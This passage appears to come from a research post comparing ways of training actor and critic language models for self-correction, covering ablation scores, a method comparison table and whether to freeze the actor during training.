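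Most of the 4.39 points don't depend on joint training, since an untrained critic produces 3.08 of them. Tailoring the critic adds 0.55, and alternating the updates adds another 0.76. People favored the jointly trained actor more strongly than that last gain would lead one to expect. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, they preferred its response 36 times and the other actor's 5 times.

Alternating also changes the actor's training data. The actor with a fixed critic learns only from revisions by the original model, while the jointly trained actor learns in later rounds from revisions by an improved version of itself. Those fresher examples might explain the 0.76 points even if updating the critic did nothing. Training the actor for three rounds with a fixed critic would settle this.

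### When to freeze the actor

The designs differ in what they leave behind after training:

| Method | Weights updated | Training signal | Critic needed at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | One model | Right answers, with a bonus for improvement | No, but it needs a second pass |
| Critique-GRPO | Actor | Right answers | No |
| ICRL | One model in both roles | Task success, and success after a critique | No, but it can help |
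| DPSDP | Actor and critic | Preferences based on right answers | Yes |
| Bi-NAC | Actor and critic | Right revisions | Yes |
| ECHO | Actor and critic | Official scores and gains in them | Not stated |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Actor and critic in turn | Preferred revisions, and TAIScore | No |

A frozen actor is clearly the better choice for testing whether critiques work. It may also be the only choice if the actor is a closed model. Xie and colleagues showed that a critic trained with one fixed actor can help another. But a critic can still write solutions when the actor is frozen. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that if the actor copies them all, the critic's reward is just its own accuracy as a solver, and we learn nothing about criticism from the gain.

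The best argument for training the actor is that it can learn to do without the critic's advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the original actor scored 75.11 after revising with its tailored critic's advice. After training on such revisions, it scored 75.96 on its first draft. Skipping the critique and revision would save two model calls on every question.

I am less convinced that fixed critics generally go stale as the actor improves. The search agent's first critic lost most of its value when the agent improved, but in the ICRL experiment two large untrained critics worked about as well as the critic trained alongside the solver. Perhaps a small critic specialised in one actor's mistakes goes out of date faster than a larger, general one.

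Researchers who train both models can still learn much of what they would have learned by freezing the actor. If they save early and late versions of each model, they can run the crossed test without further training.
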